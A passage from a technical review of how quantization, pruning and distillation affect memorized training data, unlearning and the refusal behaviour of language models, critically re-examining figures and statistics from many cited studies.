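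| Stochastic rounding, stopped early | News, NPO+GDR | 9.1 → 34.0 | 10.8 → 12.8 |
| Minimum change in outputs | News, GA+GDR | 0.0 → 24.4 | 26.1 → 35.0 |
| LoRA | Novels, NPO+GDR | 54.6 → 41.2 | 22.7 → 20.3 |
| Minimum change in weights | WMDP biology | 51.3% → 50.5% | 43.0% → 39.0% |

**Higher learning rate.** Zhang and colleagues used rates between 0.00005 and 0.0002. At 0.0001, bf16 freezes only weights larger than about 0.03, so part of the benefit may come from letting more weights move. Yuan and Yuan found evidence for this when they applied the same idea to single weights in a small model. At a rate of 0.00001, 92% of the selected weights stayed frozen and FP4 raised the forget score by 6 points. At 0.00003, 76% stayed frozen and FP4 did not raise the score. But the higher rate can damage the model. In the NPO+GDR test, the 4-bit model's score on the retain set fell from 53 to 43,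 and with GA+GDR the model lost nearly all its ability to answer general factual questions.

**Minimum change in outputs.** Mishra and Mehreen add a penalty whenever the unlearned model's score for a possible next token differs from the original model's by less than 0.5. They argue that a large difference in outputs requires weight changes large enough to cross a rounding boundary, but thousands of tiny weight changes can also add up to a large change in the output. A model could also avoid the penalty by raising every token's score by 0.5, without changing any of its probabilities.

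Their results don't support the method either. The table shows the setting they single out as the most successful, and its 4-bit score of 35.0 is almost the same as the quantized original's 36.2. Across all the settings they tried, the 4-bit scores ranged from 24.2 to 37.0, compared with 24.4 for GA+GDR without the penalty.

Abitante and colleagues trained LoRA weights at learning rates of 0.0001 or more, merged them into Llama 2 7B, and then quantized the merged model. They reasoned that LoRA tolerates a high learning rate and concentrates the weight changes, so more of them remain after rounding. LoRA alone doesn't ensure large changes, since in the planted-record experiments it changed the weights less than full fine-tuning did.

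The LoRA models were stable under quantization, and several did better than the fully fine-tuned models. With NPO+GDR on the novels, the 4-bit score on the retain set was 58.1, compared with 50.2 for full fine-tuning. But the results don't show that LoRA prevents forgotten text from returning, because almost none returned in the fully fine-tuned models either. In twelve tests of full fine-tuning, 4-bit rounding never raised the verbatim score by more than 0.4 points. Some of those models had hardly forgotten the text before quantization, such as the one in the table that still scored 54.6. On the news data, LoRA with NPO+GDR did worse than full fine-tuning, with a 4-bit score of 37.8 compared with 23.9 (lower is better).

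**Minimum change in weights.** Sadhu and colleagues first identify the ten layers that contribute most to the model's answers about the forget set. They train only those layers, leaving out the weights that matter most for the retain set. Afterwards, they enlarge every change smaller than the narrowest gap between NF4 levels to the size of that gap. They say this guarantees that the change will survive quantization.

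The guarantee holds only where the levels are separated by the narrowest gap. NF4 levels are much further apart for large weights, so a change equal to that gap can leave a large weight at the same level. The software also estimates the gap only to within a factor of about ten.

On biology questions, unlearning reduced accuracy from 76.3% to 43.0%, and NF4 quantization reduced it further to 39.0%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 60.3% to 57.3%. Without the minimum change, the model forgot less, but quantization still did not bring the knowledge back, so there was no reversal for the minimum to prevent in this test. Ordinary NPO came close to the full method, with 42.3% on the biology questions after quantization and 56.3% on general knowledge.

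**Training with rounding.** In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) include rounding in the unlearning itself by applying gradient ascent to the model and a simulated 4-bit copy at the same time, a form of quantization-aware training. They tested this on Llama 3 8B with LoRA weights kept separate from the base model. With ordinary gradient ascent, 4-bit rounding raised accuracy on the forget set from 2.8% to 26.2%. With their method it stayed near 4%, but accuracy on the retain set also fell from 52% to 4.5%, which makes the model useless.

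The experiment has two other weaknesses. When the researchers merged the LoRA weights into the base model and quantized it to NF4, the forgotten answers did not return even without the remedy. Their 8-bit simulation also probably broke the model, because forget-set accuracy after rounding was zero for every method, including methods that had barely forgotten anything and scored about 60% before rounding. The researchers interpret those zeros as evidence that 8-bit rounding is harmless.

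Two other methods appear to resist quantization, though neither was designed to. Models unlearned with *KUDA* (2026), which changes their internal representation of the forget set, showed no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, though the 4-bit models lost some general ability. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept the 4-bit verbatim score at 0.9 on the MUSE novels and 5.8 on the news articles. However, the score for answering questions about the forgotten news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8, so facts can return even when the verbatim score is low.

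## Pruning and distillation compared with quantization

Developers also shrink models by pruning, which removes parts of the network, and by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Both can change how much training text a model reveals. Comparing them with quantization helps separate the effects of rounding from those of general damage and further training.

### How pruning changes the weights

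Pruning sets weights to zero. Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as layers, neurons or attention heads (the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one).

Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, while pruning sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In the four-weight example, pruning half the block would remove 0.031 and 0.004 and keep −0.074 and 0.120. The total squared error would be about 17 times that of 4-bit rounding, nearly all of it from removing 0.031. Pruning is therefore more likely than rounding to damage a memorized passage that depends on 0.031, and less likely to damage one that depends on −0.074.

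Pruning may also save less memory than the removed weights took up. Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020) point out in *Towards Privacy Aware Deep Learning for Embedded Systems* that a weight set to zero takes up as much storage as any other weight unless the hardware can skip it.

### Removing the smallest weights

In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) applied magnitude pruning to five Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, without retraining them. They removed 10% or 15% of the weights from the smallest model and 35% or 45% from the largest, because larger models tolerate more pruning. They counted how many of 5,000 random sequences from the Pile each model completed word for word. Unlike Sasi's test, this one also counts passages that a model starts to recite after compression.

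The table shows the results for the largest model, averaged over both pruning levels and four prompt lengths.

| Part of Pythia 12B pruned | Sequences recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 7.42 |
| Every layer, same share from each | 1.6% | 8.06 |
| Whole model, smallest weights anywhere | 1.4% | 8.20 |
| Attention only | 0.8% | 10.79 |
| First quarter of the layers | 1.2% | 8.79 |
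| Last quarter of the layers | 1.0% | 8.33 |

Pruning attention reduced recitation most, and Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that attention layers store much of the memorized text. But pruning attention also raised perplexity by 45%, so general damage to the model could explain much of the drop. Pruning the last quarter of the layers more than halved recitation while raising perplexity by only 12%.

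The detailed results are inconsistent. The unpruned 410-million-weight model reproduced about 1.5% of the sequences in the tests of lighter pruning but only 0.5% in the tests of heavier pruning. Relative to these baselines, the model still reproduced 27% as many sequences after lighter pruning of the whole model and 60% as many after heavier pruning, although heavier pruning would be expected to leave fewer. The figures are therefore only a rough guide. Gupta and colleagues also recommend pruning as a defence against membership inference but did not test any such attack.

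### Removing selected heads and neurons

Gupta and colleagues had no random-pruning control, which would have shown whether it matters which parts are removed. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) included one in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*. They gave every attention head a switch that multiplies its output by 1 or 0, then trained only the switches. The training penalized both active heads and any increase in the model's loss on Wikipedia text. For the control, they removed the same number of heads at random and averaged the results over five random selections.

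They tested passages that the models were known to recite. The table shows how many passages each model completed when given 32 tokens and required to produce the next 32 exactly.

| Model | Heads kept | Passages recited | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | All 1,200 | 5,540 | 10.08 |
| | 471, selected | 473 | 9.16 |
| | 471, random | 330 | 146.82 |
| Pythia 2.8B | All 1,024 | 20,000 | 7.56 |
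| | 628, selected | 2,875 | 7.32 |
| | 628, random | 4,326 | 18.30 |
| Pythia 6.9B | All 1,024 | 20,000 | 6.90 |
| | 650, selected | 3,500 | 6.73 |
| | 650, random | 4,751 | 17.20 |

Random pruning badly damaged all three models, so they also stopped reciting most passages. In the Pythia models, however, selective pruning removed more recitation than random pruning and slightly improved perplexity, which general damage can't easily explain.

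The improvement in perplexity may not extend to other kinds of text. The researchers chose the heads using some Wikipedia articles and scored the models on others, so the switches may have adapted the models to that style. When they chose heads using LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, Pythia 2.8B kept more heads and still recited 6,995 passages. They did not report how models with heads chosen on one benchmark performed on the other.

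The baseline of 20,000 may also be too high, because even full-precision models fail to reproduce some passages on these public lists. Unless Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro filtered out such passages first, they counted some passages as lost to pruning that the unpruned model could not reproduce either. This could explain only a small part of the fall to 2,875.

Selective pruning reduced the model's confidence mainly on memorized text. In Pythia 2.8B, the average gap between the most likely token and the second most likely fell from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorized passages, but only from 2.01 to 1.86 on other text. Some of the drop on memorized passages may occur because the pruned model fails to reproduce them, since the average includes any tokens generated after the model departs from the passage.

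Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, pruned neurons specifically for their role in leaking names. They fine-tuned models on records containing personal data and trained a reference model on the same records with invented names and other details. For records that leaked, they identified the neurons that moved the fine-tuned model's internal representation furthest from the reference and set them to zero.

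In Gemma-2-2B, removing a selected 1.6% of the neurons reduced the number of names an attacker could extract from 474 to 59. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers left 489 names extractable. Perplexity on unseen text fell by 14% after the selective pruning and rose by 15% after the random pruning. Selective pruning also reduced the AUC of a membership inference attack from 0.952 to between 0.725 and 0.827, depending on the number of neurons removed.

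The method was less reliable in other models. In Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on Yelp reviews, removing 0.8% of the neurons multiplied perplexity by 55. Pruning based on leaked names also had little effect on the leakage of locations and organizations.

### Why retraining can increase leakage

Pruning often reduces accuracy, so developers commonly retrain the model afterwards. Duddu and colleagues found that in small classifiers, pruning alone made membership inference less accurate, but moderate pruning followed by retraining made it more accurate than on the original model.

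Suppose a model's average loss is 0.2 on training records and 0.8 on new ones, a gap of 0.6 that an attack can exploit. Pruning might raise these losses to 1.0 and 1.3, which narrows the gap to 0.3. If retraining on the same records then lowers the losses to 0.1 and 0.9, the gap grows to 0.8. Like rounding, magnitude pruning by itself can't add information about the training data, but retraining on that data can.

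Duddu and colleagues attribute the increase to each weight holding more information, because fewer weights must hold the same total. But repeated exposure to the data could also explain it. In *Defending Against Membership Inference Attacks on Iteratively Pruned Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Shang, Wang and colleagues found that membership inference became more successful with additional passes through the training data.

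They also compared pruning a classifier once with pruning it in five rounds, each followed by retraining. To remove 60% of the weights in five rounds, each round removes

1 − 0.4^(1/5) = 16.7%

of those that remain. Each round of retraining can take up to 21 passes through the data, or 105 in total. Eight attacks were more accurate on the models pruned in five rounds than on those pruned once.

One of their defences reduced the leak by limiting the reuse of data. It retrains on only part of the data in each pass and uses the records most prone to memorization less often. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, this cut the share of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate from 14.0% to 2.3%, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 85.8%. On a dataset of location check-ins, the share fell from 48.3% to 20.0% and accuracy fell by less than 1 point. These results support the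 idea that repeated exposure is one cause of the leak, though the defence also reduces how much the model learns overall.

Neither group tested language models. The risk should be greatest when a company retrains a pruned model on its own private records. Retraining on unrelated public text would not expose the model to those records again, although it could still change how easily an attacker can extract them.

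Quantization-aware training can also reuse private data, but it doesn't always increase leakage. Duddu and colleagues trained a clothing-image classifier with its weights and intermediate values restricted to −1 and +1. Attack accuracy was 51.1%, close to guessing, compared with 57.5% for the full-precision version. The classifier's own accuracy fell from 100% to 87.2% on training images and from 92.4% to 85.7% on new ones. Because the restricted model performed almost as well on new images as on its training images, there was little difference for an attack to detect.

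### How distillation affects memorization

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. In soft distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In hard distillation, it trains on text that the teacher generates. Quantization rounds the original model's weights, whereas a student has its own weights and learns from the teacher only through these outputs.

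Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, measured how distillation affects verbatim memorization. They fine-tuned a Pythia 12B teacher on one million web passages, then used the same passages to distill it into a student with 1.4 billion weights. For comparison, they fine-tuned a baseline of the same size as the student directly on those passages. They repeated the experiment with two other model families. The table shows how often each model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly when given the preceding 50.

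| Family | Student | Baseline | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| Qwen3 | 0.26% | 0.86% | 3.45% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.09% | 0.40% | 8.90% |

Size explains part of the difference in memorization between teacher and student, since the small baseline also memorized less than the teacher. Distillation reduced memorization further. The Pythia student predicted new text slightly better than the baseline (perplexity of 17.31 compared with 17.69), so a general loss of capability doesn't explain this further reduction.

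The training targets are a better explanation. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the actual next token toward 100%, even if that token is a random digit. If the teacher assigns the token a probability of 60%, soft distillation pushes the student only toward 60%. Borkar and colleagues found that the baseline assigned high probability to difficult passages even though its predictions were uncertain overall, while the student kept a flatter distribution and did not reproduce the passages.

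The student reproduced only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorized and the baseline had not. Hard distillation gave the same overall memorization rate of 0.07%, but the student reproduced 50 of these passages. In hard distillation, the student trains directly on the teacher's output, which contains the original text when the teacher reproduces a memorized passage.

Hard distillation can increase memorization. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) found that students trained on a teacher's translations memorized more than models of the same size trained on the original data. Exact matches rose by 3.4% and extractive memorization by 57%. In translation, unlike in continuing web text, the source sentence strongly constrains the answer, and the teacher may reproduce the original translation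 more often. That may explain why the result differs from Borkar and colleagues' result, but neither study tests this explanation.

### What students inherit without seeing the private data

Borkar and colleagues trained their student model on the same passages as its teacher. A company might instead train a teacher on private data and distill it using only public text, hoping to keep the private data out of the student. If the public text is unrelated to the private records, the student can't reveal more about them than the teacher's weights do, but it can still reveal some of what the teacher learned.

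Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, tested six distillation methods. They trained the teacher on half of a set of 11,000 instructions and answers, then distilled it into students using the other half. They then attacked the students to find out which records the teacher had been trained on.

All six distillation methods leaked membership. One of the strongest attacks had an average AUC of about 0.68 on the largest GPT-2 student, compared with 0.98 on the teacher. Its advantage over random guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, was roughly 37% as large on the student. Confident identification fell much more. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attacks identified an average of about 18% of members from the GPT-2 teacher but only about 1.6% from its students.

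Three choices affected the leak:

- **Student size.** The average AUC fell from 0.610 for the largest GPT-2 student to 0.576 for the smallest, but the smallest also performed worse on the task.
- **Loss function.** Standard KL divergence, which penalizes a student for missing answers the teacher considers likely, leaked most. Reverse KL, which penalizes answers the teacher considers unlikely, leaked least.
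- **Training text.** Replacing all the public answers with text generated by the student raised the strongest attack's AUC from 0.76 to 0.83 for an OPT student with 1.3 billion weights.

The evidence on verbatim memorization is less clear. Zhang and colleagues report that students memorize 11.35% of the samples their teacher memorizes, but this is the share of samples for which student and teacher reproduced the same number of tokens, not an extraction rate.

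Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) show in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* how a teacher can pass on records that the student never sees. They trained a small transformer on 30% of the sums in a modular addition table and stopped before it learned the general rule. They then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for some of those sums. With enough of these sums, the student also answered the remaining memorized ones perfectly, but it still failed on most sums the teacher had never seen.

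The student was able to copy the teacher's function, including the memorized answers, because the probabilities contained enough information about it. For example, suppose a linear teacher has 1,600 weights and produces one score per input. Its scores for 1,600 independent inputs are enough to solve for every weight and so recover its answers for all other inputs. A language-model student is usually much smaller than its teacher and is trained on far too little of the teacher's behaviour to copy it this completely.

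The effect depended on temperature, a number that divides the teacher's scores before the software converts them to probabilities. If two tokens' scores differ by 2, their probabilities are 88% and 12% at a temperature of 1, but 73% and 27% at a temperature of 2. Leakage increased with temperature in Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, whereas Borkar and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced verbatim memorization. The two experiments measure different things. A flatter distribution trains the student less strongly to reproduce the exact text, but reveals more about how the teacher ranks the alternatives.

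### How rounding differs

For a similar loss of general ability, magnitude pruning and rounding seem to remove similar amounts of memorized text. Pruning the whole model raised perplexity by 6% to 11% in the three largest Pythia models, which then recited 32% to 73% as much memorized text as before (calculated from Gupta and colleagues' averages). Two 4-bit formats each raised perplexity by about 10% in the 1-billion-weight model that Sasi tested, which then recited 55% and 60% as much as before. The models and passages differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that rounding is especially good at removing memorized text.

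Selective pruning can do better than ordinary quantization because it targets particular parts of the model. Ordinary quantization sets its levels to keep weights or outputs close to the original, regardless of which ones reveal private data. An obvious experiment would be to use coarser rounding for the neurons that leak private data than for the rest, but none of these researchers tried it.

Rounding also keeps a model close to its original weights, which matters after unlearning. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-weight model on English and Korean, then used unlearning to suppress its Korean. The model quickly regained the language when they fine-tuned it on Korean text. A student with random starting weights, trained to imitate the unlearned model's outputs, relearned Korean much more slowly. Unlearning had suppressed Korean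 in the outputs but left the ability in the weights, so a student trained on those outputs picked up little of it.

Distilling into random weights requires training a new model, so Lee and colleagues also tried adding noise to the unlearned model's weights and repairing the damage by distillation. At its strongest setting, this method matched the robustness of retraining without the unwanted data while using 60% to 80% of the compute.

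Shaaban and Elmahallawy warn that pruned information might return after fine-tuning or quantization, but they did not test this. Quantization can restore unlearned text when rounding erases the changes that unlearning made to the weights. It seems unlikely to restore pruned information this way, because pruning sets weights to exactly zero. Symmetric round-to-nearest and NF4 both have a level at zero, so those weights stay there. Fine-tuning is the more plausible risk, because it can change the remaining weights to compensate for those removed.

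## Safety tests of quantized models

Developers usually teach a chat model to refuse harmful requests late in training, after it has learned most of what it knows. Quantization sometimes undoes unlearning, which also comes late, so it might remove some refusals too. To check, researchers send the same harmful requests to the original and quantized models and compare the answers. Their results range from no measurable change to the loss of most refusals. Some of this variation reflects real differences between models and quantization methods, and some comes from how researchers count refusals.

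### Human ratings of four methods

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) describes a 2025 audit in which Kharinaev and colleagues tested 66 quantized copies of four models. They compiled 1,067 questions that a chat model should decline or handle cautiously. Five people rated each of 4,268 answers. The majority rating determined each answer's label, and ties went to the more cautious label. The researchers also built an automatic judge from a language model, and it matched the human verdict on 92% of the answers on which the raters agreed.

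One study compared four post-training methods, AWQ, QUIK, QuIP# and AQLM. At 4 bits, QUIK, which also rounds the numbers passing between layers, was the safest method for Llama-3.1-8B but did badly on Mistral-7B. AWQ was the safest for Mistral but noticeably reduced Llama's safety. Developers therefore can't rely on results from one model to choose a safe method for another. At 2 bits, AQLM, which stores several weights together as one code, preserved safety better than QuIP#.

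As a control, the audit included a version of Llama that someone had modified to remove its refusals. The open-ended questions clearly separated this version from the ordinary model, but a multiple-choice safety test did not. On the multiple-choice test, the 4-bit copies scored higher on average than the originals. Choosing the safe answer from a list evidently requires something different from declining a harmful request.

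### Stable quality and fewer refusals

Many developers check a quantized model's general quality first and test its safety later or not at all. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether this practice is safe, using 51 combinations of model and format. The combinations cover six models with 1 to 7 billion weights and include GGUF files from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, five AWQ copies and six GPTQ copies. Kadadekar measured quality partly with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a model's answer with a reference answer.

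In nine copies, quality fell by less than 2 points or rose, while refusals fell by at least 10 points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
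| | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine are among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. A developer who looked only at quality would probably have approved all of them. The number of bits does not explain the pattern, since Q3_K_S uses fewer bits than AWQ and did much less damage to the same Llama model. In Kapelinski and Kreutz's experiments on planted records, AWQ and GPTQ also stopped Llama-3.2-1B from reciting secrets that Q4_K_M sometimes preserved. These two formats may disturb this small model more.

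The changes in refusal rate are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests that each copy was tested on 220 prompts. With that many prompts, even the smallest drop in the table is larger than sampling error would usually produce.

Kadadekar's other argument against relying on quality scores is weaker than the evidence from the nine copies. For each of 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. But each correlation was calculated from only a handful of formats, and chance would produce the same pattern. If quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would show the same sign for only one pair in 32. The result gives no reason to trust quality as a guide to safety, but it doesn't prove that the relationship reverses between models.

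### Looking for warning signs inside the model

Kadadekar also looked for internal measurements that could identify the dangerous copies, using 17 versions of the six models: the 16-bit originals and the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. Three measurements were of little use:

- **Uncertainty about the first token.** Copies that lost refusals while keeping their quality did not differ detectably from the others.
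- **The refusal direction.** This is a pattern in the model's internal values that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 in every copy, including those that had lost most of their refusals.
- **Changes in confidence.** These also failed to separate dangerous copies from safe ones.

For the fourth measurement, Kadadekar picked out the 5% of neurons in each layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless requests. Quantization error was 1.39 times as large in these neurons as in the rest. But the ratio was about the same whether or not a copy had lost its refusals, so developers can't use it to predict which copies are dangerous. With only 11 quantized copies, the study could have missed weaker warning signs.

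A screen based on the wording of refusals did better. It combines four features, such as how often a model's refusals begin the same way. The screen flagged all nine copies in the table and a tenth whose quality had fallen slightly more, and it cleared 23 of the 45 quantized copies. However, Kadadekar set its thresholds on those same copies. The screen also requires running harmful requests through the model, and a developer who has done that can count the refusals directly.

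### Phrase searches and judges

The refusal rates in the table come from a phrase search, which Kadadekar's *Technical Report 134 v3* describes as about 15 text patterns. When a language model, Gemma 3 12B, judged the answers instead, the largest changes were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. These changes are smaller than the 62 and 68 points in the table but still severe.

How refusals are counted matters more for the moderate losses. By the judge's count, no Q3_K_S copy's refusal rate changed by more than 8.2 points, so the Llama-3.2-1B copy in that format would fall below the 10-point threshold. For Mistral-7B in Q4_K_M, the phrase search and the judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart. The losses of 12 and 16 points in other Mistral copies therefore need to be confirmed with a method that can detect Mistral's way of refusing.

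Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers. The judges agreed on 89.9% of them, and every copy Kadadekar marked as dangerous stayed in that group. Agreement was 91.1% on harmful requests but only 73.8% on truthfulness, so the study's refusal results are more reliable than its truthfulness results.

The paper also gives a kappa of 0.873, where kappa is agreement corrected for chance:

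kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

An observed agreement of 0.899 and a kappa of 0.873 imply a chance agreement of only about 0.2. Two judges who use each of two labels about equally often would agree by chance half the time. The calculation probably pooled labels from different tasks, which makes chance agreement look lower than it was. With a chance agreement of 0.5, kappa would be about 0.80 overall and 0.48 for truthfulness. The overall figure is still good, but both judges are language models and could make the same mistakes.

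A model can avoid giving harmful answers without refusing, by answering vaguely or changing the subject, so a lower refusal rate doesn't always mean that it gives harmful answers more often. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) gives an example that doesn't involve quantization. GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46% of harmful requests and gave harmful answers to 2.7%. When it ran inside a drug-research agent, it refused 8.7% and gave harmful answers to 1.3%.

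### Software and chat templates

The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-1B both scored more than 8 points higher than the baseline on BERTScore. Rounding the weights should not improve a model much, so something other than the weights may have changed.

Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, and the AWQ and GPTQ copies in other software. Because the 51 combinations include only one baseline per model, either the GGUF copies or the AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in different software from their baseline. The 6-bit and 8-bit GGUF files stayed within 3 points of their baselines on the judge's count, which suggests that the baselines ran in Ollama too.

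Different software can format the same request differently. Prompts for a chat model normally follow a template, fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Ollama normally adds this text automatically. A script written for other software may omit it or use another version, and the model may then continue the user's text instead of answering as an assistant. That alone could change the refusal rate. Running the 16-bit originals and the AWQ and GPTQ copies in the same software, with the same template, would show how much of the loss comes from rounding.

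Twagirayezu and Mitra came closer to this design. They loaded the original and quantized models with different software libraries, but formatted requests to both with the model's own template if it had one. They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 450 harmful medical requests and counted refusals by keyword. GPTQ at 8 bits changed refusal rates little. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose slightly, perhaps because of an error in the keyword search.

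Their percentages are relative to the original score, so small changes can look large. The largest loss, 28.3% in the medical model Meditron-7B, is a fall from 10.2% to 7.3%, or 13 of the 450 requests, which could be chance. Qwen's 17.8% loss is 30 requests, which is just beyond sampling error. Qwen lost only 1.7% of its score on a medical exam, while the other general-purpose model lost 11.2%, so its 17.8% loss here supports Kadadekar's warning about relying on quality scores. However, that loss is much smaller than the ones Kadadekar found in models with 1 to 3 billion weights, and the difference could come from model size as well as from the software.

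### Sampling error in two Qwen models

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) examined whether quantization damages some abilities more than others. They tested Qwen3-4B at 8 bits, with AWQ, and with a plain 4-bit method they call INT4, which uses no calibration text. Their tests included SORRY-Bench, which consists of harmful requests, and DeceptionBench, which tests whether a model will go along with deception. Another language model judged 300 answers per test.

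| Format | Follows instructions | Gives useful answers to ordinary requests | Complies with deceptive requests | Complies with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 83.3% | 66.0% | 42.7% | 14.7% |
| 8-bit | 80.3% | 62.7% | 47.0% | 13.3% |
| AWQ | 77.7% | 62.3% | 45.3% | 11.0% |
| INT4 | 82.3% | 57.7% | 53.7% | 19.0% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that safeguards degrade significantly, but they report no confidence intervals and list this as a limitation. The standard error of a difference between two rates, each from *n* prompts, is approximately

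√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*].

For harmful requests in INT4, this gives

√[(0.147 × 0.853 + 0.190 × 0.810) / 300] = 0.031,

or 3.1 points. The rise of 4.3 points is only 1.4 standard errors. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 10.3, so the true effect could be zero. The same two rates from 600 prompts would have been just beyond sampling error.

For deceptive requests, the standard error is

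√[(0.427 × 0.573 + 0.537 × 0.463) / 300] = 0.041,

or 4.1 points. The rise of 11 points is 2.7 standard errors, with an interval from 3.1 to 18.9. Chance would produce a difference this large in about 1 of 150 comparisons. The table contains 12 comparisons with bf16, so the chance that at least one of them would look this strong is about 8%, if they are independent. The result is good evidence of a real change but not conclusive.

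These formulas treat the two sets of answers as independent, although both models received the same prompts. A better test would count how many prompts changed from refusal to compliance and how many changed back. INT4 complied with 13 more harmful requests than bf16 did. If 13 requests changed to compliance and none changed back, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If 33 changed to compliance and 20 changed back, the same net rise would be within sampling error. Publishing the result for each prompt would make this test possible.

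A second test of the same model adds evidence that INT4 quantization increases compliance with unsafe requests. On 426 SORRY-Bench prompts, scored by that benchmark's own judge, compliance rose from 35.9% to 44.1%, a difference of 2.5 standard errors. Baseline compliance was only 14.7% in the first test, which used a different judge and included example answers in the prompt. Changing the test setup therefore shifted the compliance rate by 21 points, far more than quantization did in either test. Because of this, refusal rates from different studies are not comparable, and only the change within one setup is informative about quantization's effect.

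The AWQ copy complied with fewer harmful requests than the original model, but the difference is within sampling error. The 8-point gap between AWQ and INT4 is larger than sampling error can explain. Both formats use 4 bits, so the quantization method made a measurable difference here. AWQ did better than INT4 in this test, although it was among the worst formats in Kadadekar's study.

### Incoherent answers counted as compliance

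Agnihotri and colleagues also tested the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on 450 SORRY-Bench prompts. INT4 quantization appeared to raise compliance with harmful requests from 56.7% to 77.6%, but many of the answers were nonsense. When asked for a cruel insult, for example, the model repeated variations of the word "insinuating". The researchers marked an answer as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats.

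| Format of Qwen3-1.7B | Counted as compliant | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 56.7% | 3.1% |
| 8-bit | 59.8% | 3.8% |
| AWQ | 60.2% | 7.6% |
| INT4 | 77.6% | 42.0% |

Some of the INT4 answers counted as compliant were incoherent. Of the 450 answers, 349 counted as compliant and 189 were incoherent. Only 101 answers counted as non-compliant, so at least 88 of the incoherent ones must have counted as compliant. At most 261 answers (58%) were both compliant and coherent. If all 189 incoherent answers counted as compliant, the figure would be 160 (36%).

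In bf16, between 54% and 57% of answers were compliant and coherent. So the rate of coherent compliance in the INT4 copy rose by at most about 4 points, and it may have fallen by as much as 21 points. The apparent rise of 21 points is therefore not good evidence that the copy provides more harmful help. Researchers would have to read the answers to know whether it does, because a repetitive answer can still contain some dangerous information.

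*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports a more extreme case. SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method that also rounds the values passing between layers, left Gemma-7B producing only invalid or irrelevant text. Two tests of harmful requests still recorded a 100% attack success rate. Al Hakim and colleagues noticed the problem and excluded this quantized model from their later analysis, but an automated test without that check would have shown a total loss of safety.

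Multiple-choice tests can miss this kind of collapse because the model never has to write an answer. The INT4 copy of Qwen3-1.7B solved 9% of a set of programming problems, compared with 41% for the original. On multiple-choice tests of bias, ethics and expert knowledge, the same copy lost only 3 to 5 points.

Quantization can also sharply lower a model's score on a multiple-choice safety exam while only slightly increasing how often it gives harmful answers. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, GPTQ reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one such exam from 76.5% to 34.7%, but its rate of harmful answers rose only from 6.1% to 6.7% on one open-ended test and from 9.7% to 11.0% on another. Multiple-choice scores are therefore a poor substitute for examining the model's written answers.

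### Calibration text

AWQ and GPTQ usually use ordinary text, such as encyclopedia articles, for calibration. This text contains few harmful requests and even fewer refusals, so the rounding might preserve the parts of a model that matter for articles at the expense of those that matter for refusing. This could explain why these formats did so badly in Kadadekar's study.

The evidence on calibration data is mixed, and refusals can evidently weaken with or without it. The INT4 method raised compliance in Qwen3-4B without using any calibration text, while AWQ did not raise it. *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the early warnings about safety came from a few methods that use no calibration data.

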